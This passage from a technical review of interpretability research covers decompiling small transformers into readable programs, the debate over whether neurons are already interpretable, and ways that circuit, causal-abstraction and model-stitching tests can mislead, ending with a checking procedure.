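The first stage rewrites the whole network in this language. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, one can split the stream into a separate term for each route that information can take from the input. For instance, a head in the first layer can match tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, or positions with positions, so it needs four select operations. The network's weights become matrices in the program. Their rows and columns often stand for tokens or positions, which people can read, rather than arbitrary directions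 in the residual stream.

The rewriting is exact only if layer normalisation divides by a constant. The divisor normally depends on the input, so Huang and colleagues replace it with constants trained to change the output as little as possible. This replacement failed for one of their models.

An exact program is usually unreadable. Each head reads every variable from the earlier layers, so the number of lines grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most common letter in a string, a model with one layer and four heads gives 56 lines, and one with four layers and four heads gives 16,201,616.

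The second stage removes whatever the model doesn't need. A trainable gate on each part of the program can replace it with a constant, and training lowers the KL divergence from the original model's output while penalising open gates. This happens in steps, so the software never has to write out all 16 million lines. Both models for the most common letter shrink to equivalent three-line programs:

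1. Average the token variable over all positions so far.
2. Use the averages for ordinary letters as logits, multiplied by a large constant.
3. Convert the logits to probabilities.

On the string "o b r o", with a special token at each end, the averages are 2/6 for "o" and 1/6 each for "b" and "r", so the program outputs "o".

In the third stage, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "key equals query" or "keep only the largest entry". If none fits, it makes the matrix sparse with whole-number entries, or a researcher inspects how the function's outputs depend on its inputs. Huang and colleagues accept a program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it gives the same answers as the model at every position they score.

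The program for copying a string without repeated tokens consists entirely of library operations. It stores the previous token at each position. To continue the copy, it finds the position whose stored token matches the current token and outputs the token at that position. For example, if the string is "1 3 4 2" and the copy has reached "1 3", the current token is 3. The position that stores 3 as its previous token holds 4, so the program outputs 4. Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head, and the software found it without being set up to search for it.

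The program for sorting numbers is readable even though it doesn't reduce to library operations. It attends to numbers larger than the current one, most strongly to the smallest of them, and then keeps only the largest entry of the result. Another program checks nested brackets up to a depth of four. The task requires counts, but the program averages the tokens so far, which gives proportions. Because the start marker always occurs exactly once, its proportion serves as a unit. For example, after two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the proportions are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. Opening brackets exceed closing ones by 1/4, or one unit, so one bracket is still open. The program allows another opening bracket as long as this difference is less than four units.

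### Where decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested whether they still worked on inputs of 51 to 150.

| | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Didn't work on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

They see this as evidence that transformers generalize to longer inputs when they have learned a short program, and that other models rely on more tangled mechanisms. The test may exaggerate the contrast because it includes inputs of up to 150 tokens. A program for a model that breaks down beyond 50 tokens therefore has to reproduce the model's mistakes as well. Such a model could have a simple algorithm for short inputs and still fail the test.

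The five formal languages are more of a problem for the method, because decompilation failed on them even though the model handled longer inputs. A model can evidently behave as if it had a general rule even when decompilation doesn't produce a short program. The rule might exist in a form that D-RASP expresses badly, or the pruning might have missed it.

A program that passes has better support than one that only imitates the model's answers, because it began as an exact or nearly exact rewriting of the weights and was pruned by intervening on the model's own parts. The third stage provides less assurance about individual steps, because a library function can give the right final answers without matching the original function on every input. The 90% limit also allows the program and the model to disagree on up to one input in ten, and those could include the inputs a safety engineer cares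 about most.

Each of these models does one task. Huang and colleagues think it plausible that language models contain separate small programs for separate tasks, but they haven't tested this.

### How large a model each method has handled

| Method | Largest model | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Any model other than the sparse one |
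| Bridges | Dense model with 4 layers | Whether the dense model takes the same steps |
| Sparse post-training of attention | OLMo-7B | The MLPs, and the original model's circuits |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published | The error terms, and how attention patterns arise |
| Transformer Programs | Small transformers built for the purpose | Transformers trained in the usual way |
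| MIPS | Small recurrent networks | Networks without a simple discrete state |
| Decompilation to D-RASP | 4 layers with 4 heads each | Inputs on which program and model disagree |

The methods that have handled networks with billions of parameters convert only part of the network. Draye and colleagues found training a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo-7B too expensive, and the largest publicly available one they knew of was for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

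### Whether neurons are already readable

This work may be unnecessary if the neurons of ordinary models are already readable. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Several studies from 2026 dispute how serious this problem is.

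In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". The paper measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average. For example, if the preference is 4 logits in the full model, 3.8 with the circuit alone, and zero with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95.

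Earlier comparisons treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear step, and this alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, as few as with SAE features. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the circuit counts a neuron separately for each token. They also traced how the model answers a two-step question, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, and could change the answer by altering the neurons for the intermediate step. Unlike SAE features, neurons need no extra training and leave no error terms.

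This result also affects how to interpret the 16-fold difference that OpenAI reported. Gao and colleagues counted single entries of the residual stream as nodes in both kinds of model. In a dense model these entries are largely arbitrary, because one can rotate the residual stream without changing the output. Counting nodes differently might therefore reduce the difference.

A small circuit is not necessarily readable, so others have examined what neurons respond to. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that apparently unrelated jobs usually grow out of one another during training.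 One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on what one counts as a single job and how weak an activation one considers.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata later studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's real activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by ablating it. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

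Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports this. In November, Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the output, instead of what makes it fire, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron can still fire for unrelated subjects at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect is easy to describe, but someone who knows only that it fired can't tell which subject the text is about.

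*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods. These neurons also detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Replies to the neuron-basis argument

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replies that Goodfire's figure for weak activations comes from a single model, and that the test left one always-active expert untouched. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. The share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if all of these neurons are readable, the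 explanation of a single token is much longer for a larger model.

Reading individual neurons also doesn't explain the connections between them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons are probably free of superposition, but expects it in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression. That stream connects neurons in different layers, so understanding two neurons doesn't show whether or how one affects the other. Weight-sparse training removes most of the links between neurons and the stream, and the attention methods address attention heads, which a description of the neurons doesn't cover.

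testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished architectures, though at least some probably do.

Because of this debate, comparing a conversion with an unreadable black box is no longer enough. Anyone who proposes a sparse model, a set of transcoders or a program should show that, for the same amount of work, it predicts the effects of interventions on the original model better than the original's neurons do.

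## How a conversion can pass its tests and still mislead

A conversion can meet every limit in its specification and still lead people to a wrong explanation. Several explanations may fit the source model equally well, or the map between two models may be flexible enough to fit anything. Two models may also reach the same answers from different information, and the test set may contain none of the inputs on which they differ.

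### Several explanations can fit one network

XOR is a function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network could compute it with four hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b), h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄)

The original network outputs 1 or 0, and we count anything above 0.25 as a 1. Suppose one researcher deletes h₃ and h₄. The output is now 0.5 or 0, every answer is still right, and the researcher concludes that the network checks for "a without b" or "b without a". Another researcher deletes h₁ and h₂, also gets every answer right, and concludes that the network checks for "a or b" and rules out "both". The original network does both calculations and adds the results.

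Ablation in the full network exposes the mistake. For the input (1, 0), the first explanation predicts that setting h₁ to zero will change the answer, and the second predicts the same for h₃. But setting either one to zero leaves the output at 0.5, which still counts as a 1. A target built from h₁ and h₂ alone would give the right answers, but ablating h₁ would change the target's answer and not the source's.

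Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a network trained to compute XOR. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons, which is small enough to search exhaustively. They first looked for circuits that give every right answer on their own, and found 85. The neurons in each circuit could be labelled as logic gates in 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that match them perfectly under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 different ways.

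Some of these circuits probably differ very little, since adding an unimportant connection to a perfect circuit can give another perfect circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that most of the explanations are incompatible, meaning they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

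It is impossible to count every circuit in a language model that can do a task, but one can search for alternatives to a circuit already found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of connections in GPT-2 that can complete the Mary and John sentences with everything else set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each completes every sentence correctly. They share only 96 connections, although random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

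The usual reverse test, which removes one set of connections and keeps the rest of the model, doesn't reveal that a rival set exists. When Chen and colleagues removed either set, accuracy fell to about 46%, which makes each set look indispensable. They conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for this task, all available in normal operation. The search may also have assembled combinations that the intact model doesn't use, because there are many ways to choose about 1,200 connections out of 32,500. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would help distinguish these possibilities.

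A circuit can also consist of parts that the model needs for almost any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits made of whole components, such as MLPs, in five models. Ablating the circuit for one task harmed an unrelated task about as much as the task it was found for. Tests of whether a circuit explains a task should therefore also measure how ablating it affects other tasks.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts and controls the network's behaviour. A researcher with a practical aim can then use whichever is most convenient. But to claim that a source and a target work the same way, the researcher needs to search for rival explanations and find an intervention for which they predict different results.

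### A flexible map can supply the algorithm

A test of causal abstraction depends on the map that translates activations into an algorithm's variables and back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any invertible map is allowed, there is one that perfectly matches almost any network to any algorithm for the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.

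The match is possible because an unrestricted map can work as a lookup table. Each activation identifies the input that produced it, so the map can pair every combination of base and donor inputs with an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. This only requires the network to produce different activations for different inputs, which a network with random weights also does.

One experiment tested this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the Mary and John task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. With a nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of a linear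 map roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

An untrained network with random weights makes a good control. If the same kind of map scores as well on that network, the score is not evidence about what training produced. Testing on new inputs can also reveal that a map is misleading. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were absent from its training data, accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names.

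Philosophers had already worried that any physical system might count as implementing any computation. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), many presumed that requirements about causes and counterfactuals would prevent this. The theorem shows that these requirements are not enough unless the translation is also restricted. Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps or rotations, assuming that networks store information along directions in activation space. This restriction rules out lookup tables, but it may also miss information stored in other ways.

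### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and one of its activations holds two numbers, c and t. The value of c is 1 if the last digits carry and 0 if they don't, but the later layers don't use it. They add t to the answer, but t is normally zero. We can also describe this activation with the coordinates u = c and w = t − 10c, so that t = w + 10u.

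1. The base input is 27 + 64, and the network answers 91. Here c is 1 and t is 0, so u is 1 and w is −10.
2. The donor input is 18 + 11, which has no carry, so its u is 0.
3. Swapping u into the base gives u = 0 and w = −10. Converting back gives t = −10, and the network answers 81.

An algorithm with a "carry the one" variable also predicts 81. But the change of coordinates created the link between c and t, so the test can pass even if the network doesn't use c to carry. If we define w as t − 7c instead, the same swap gives 84, which would support an algorithm in which carrying adds 7.

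In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this fault in real models by using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was enough to find an apparent carry variable, but the same information about carrying could also shift answers by amounts other than 10. In Pythia-1B, a similar map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although no competent model of English should follow that rule.

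A pure rotation is less prone to this because it can't amplify anything. In the example, swapping one rotated coordinate could change t by at most half the difference in c. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, rotations can also produce false matches.

Two checks revealed the problem with the carry variable. In the first, an ablation, the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had used, and Llama's accuracy on the additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model therefore hardly needed those dimensions, although other components might have compensated for the loss.

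The second check was to set the two coordinates to many values and record how the output changed. For a variable the network really uses, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, unaltered sentences of each type already lie in the region that produces the answer for that type. For the false carry variable, all the unaltered prompts, with or without a carry, lay in a region where the output did not change. The output began to change only when the coordinates moved in a perpendicular direction.

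Researchers disagree about when such an intervention is illegitimate. Makelov and others earlier described a special case, using normally inactive directions, and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu and others replied that an intervention isn't illegitimate merely because it uses directions that later layers ignore. That defence is weaker for subject gender and verb number, because the two are unrelated in English.

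### A stitch can join unrelated models

Two models can be stitched together successfully even when they represent different information, although people often take a successful stitch as evidence that the information is similar. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained some image classifiers to recognise coloured digits and ignore the colour, and others to do the opposite. They then trained stitches on images in which each digit always had the same background colour. A colour classifier's early layers, stitched to a digit classifier's later layers, did better than the digit classifier on its own.

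The colour classifier might have passed on some information about shape, so the researchers ruled this out by using plain coloured squares with no digit. The stitch learned to make the digit classifier output "0" for one colour, "1" for another, and so on. In another test, they replaced the first model with random vectors scattered around one centre for each class.

| Source of the activations | Model that receives them | Receiver's accuracy on its own task | Best accuracy with a stitch |
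|---|---|---|---|
| Colour classifier, shown plain squares | Classifier of grey digits | 99.0% | 100% |
| Clusters of random vectors | Classifier of photographs (ImageNet) | 76.1% | 100% |
| Photograph classifier, shown ten kinds of object | Classifier of birdsong | 78.0% | 88.4% |

Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked mainly because the activations formed well-separated clusters. A linear map can usually move ten separate clusters in a high-dimensional space to ten places where the receiver outputs the required labels. This holds whether the clusters represent colours, birds or nothing. When the researchers scattered the random vectors more widely, accuracy fell. Stitches into early layers also often failed. In the second block of the photograph classifier, the random vectors reached only about 4% accuracy.

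The researchers stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the stitch to give every digit the next digit's label, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. A model certainly represents 7s and 8s differently, so a method that can match them can't show that two representations have the same meaning.

The training objective affects how strict a test stitching is. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) says that stitches trained on final outputs can be too forgiving, because they can exploit irregularities in how the models make decisions. Matching activations directly can be too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect later layers. The paper proposes training the stitch so that both the receiver's later activations and its output resemble those it normally produces. The stitches between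 language models described earlier were trained to match activations directly, so they had much less freedom than those in the table.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* traces the false matches to what each model ignores. A colour classifier ignores shape and a digit classifier ignores colour, but ordinary stitching doesn't test for either of these invariances. Images in which colour and shape conflict can test for them. If 0s were always red in the stitch's training data, a red 7 is such an image. The digit classifier alone outputs "7", while the stitched model probably outputs "0".

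### How Model Alignment Search restricts the match

A stitch can also succeed by using part of an activation that has no effect on the first model's behaviour. Suppose model A's activation is (r, e), and both numbers hold the right answer, but A's later layers use only r. A stitch could pass e to model B, and B would still answer correctly.

Grant's method, Model Alignment Search, makes this harder. It extends Distributed Alignment Search to two models, with a separate rotation for each, Q_A and Q_B. To transfer information from B to A, it calculates

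h_new = Q_A⁻¹[(I − D_A)Q_A h_A + D_B Q_B h_B]

where h_A is A's activation on the base input and h_B is B's activation on the donor input. If the swap works, A gives the answer that belongs to the donor input. Training covers swaps from A to B, from B to A, and between two inputs within each model.

In the example, the method can't succeed by choosing e, because model A's answer doesn't depend on it. Swapping e between two inputs in A wouldn't change the answer, and neither would writing B's information into e. Only r works in every direction. Grant reports the score for the worst direction, so the reported score is high only if every direction scores well.

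In one experiment, recurrent networks learned to read a series of up to 20 objects and then produce the same number of responses. Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions to transfer this behaviour between two of the networks, while an ordinary stitch was nearly perfect with two. Stitching is easier because it replaces the receiver's whole activation, so it needs only one working activation per answer and doesn't have to reproduce how the receiver's activations normally vary.

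Grant also compared a recurrent network with a transformer that recounts the objects at every step instead of keeping a running total. Correlation-based measures, including CKA, suggested considerable similarity between their hidden states. Model Alignment Search correctly gave a low score, because changing one activation in the transformer doesn't change a total that the network will recalculate.

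The method doesn't guarantee that the chosen coordinates are free of irrelevant activity. If every test image had matching cues, it would probably also miss the difference between the colour and digit classifiers. Each classifier computes the class from its own cue, so swapping that class into the other classifier would work in both directions. Tests of this method therefore also need images with conflicting cues.

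### A rule that applies to one input in 10,000

A target can also match the source on almost every input but lack one rule. Suppose a shop's model approves refund requests unless the customer's account is frozen, as it is for 1 request in 10,000. For a frozen account, the source gives "refuse" a probability of 0.99 and "approve" 0.01. The target, which has lost the rule, gives "refuse" 0.01 and "approve" 0.99. The two models give identical probabilities on all other requests.

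The KL divergence for a frozen account is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99), or about 4.5 nats. Averaged over all requests, it is only 0.00045 nats.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Average KL divergence, with a limit of 0.01 nats | 0.00045, so the target passes |
| Share of preferred answers that change, with a limit of 1% | 0.01%, so the target passes |
| Chance that 5,000 random requests include no frozen account | 61% |
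| 300 requests written to involve frozen accounts | The source prefers to refuse all of them, and the target prefers to approve all of them |

The lost rule alone would raise the average divergence to 0.01 nats only if the divergence for each frozen account were 100 nats. A sample of about 30,000 random requests has a 95% chance of including a frozen account, and the largest divergence in the sample would probably expose the problem.

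An explanation based on this target would be accurate about the target but wrong about the source. Interchange interventions on ordinary requests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two models treat those requests the same way. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) makes a related criticism of interchange intervention accuracy, which is usually a single number that gives little information about where an explanation holds. An accuracy of 95% could mean scattered errors or complete failure on one type of input, so researchers should report the result for each type separately.

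If nobody knows which rare rules exist, a random sample is an inefficient way to look for them. A researcher could instead choose inputs that strongly activate usually inactive neurons or features in the source model, since a rare rule may depend on them. The researcher could also search directly for inputs on which the two models disagree most.

### Checking a claimed conversion

The following procedure combines these checks. It applies to converted models, maps between models and circuits that someone presents as an explanation.

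1. **Use new and deliberately unusual inputs.** Keep the test inputs separate from those used to fit the map or train the target. Include new names, longer texts, rare cases and inputs with conflicting cues. Report the results for each type, along with the largest differences.

2. **Run the same analysis on controls.** Repeat it on a network with random weights, with permuted labels and with an algorithm that the model can't plausibly use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper shows that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from a language model with random weights. It also suggests more specific controls, such as randomising one block or using a partly trained model. If the real model scores 95% and a control scores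 93%, most of the score has nothing to do with what the model learned. Controls matter especially for bridges, because training shapes the sparse model to fit the dense one.

3. **Make matching interventions in the source and the target.** Swap and ablate corresponding parts in both models, and transfer information in both directions. Ablate the same parts on unrelated tasks, and include random changes of equal size, as *PRISM* did with random steering directions.

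4. **Predict results on the source in advance.** Use the target to predict what new interventions will do to the source, and write the predictions down before running them. Suppose 160 of 200 interventions leave the source's answer unchanged. Someone who always predicts "no change" is right 80% of the time, so a score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The 40 interventions that change the answer need a separate score. If there is a rival explanation, choose interventions for which it makes a different prediction.

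5. **Count what remains unexplained.** Report how much of the variation in activations the map misses, how much of the output depends on error terms, and on how many inputs the source and target disagree. Also list the behaviours and parts of the source that the explanation doesn't cover.

| Step | Faults it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New and unusual inputs | Maps that memorise, models that use different cues, and lost rules that the inputs cover | Rival explanations with the same answers |
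| Controls | Maps and searches that can fit almost anything, and stitches that need only separate clusters | False links that exist only in a trained model, unless an implausible algorithm exposes them |
| Matching interventions | Use of activity that doesn't affect behaviour, and explanations that cover one of several routes | Rare rules that the chosen inputs never trigger |
| Advance predictions | Explanations that fit only the results already known | Errors in cases nobody chose to predict |
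| Count of what is unexplained | Partial explanations that someone presents as complete | Whether the unexplained part matters |

None of these steps can show that an explanation is the only one. Testing can rule out rival explanations only when they predict different results for an intervention that someone tries. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each variable is represented.

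The procedure could also miss a rare rule that nobody suspects. Only a proof could rule one out, and the proof methods described earlier work only for small networks or for conversions that leave the weights unchanged.
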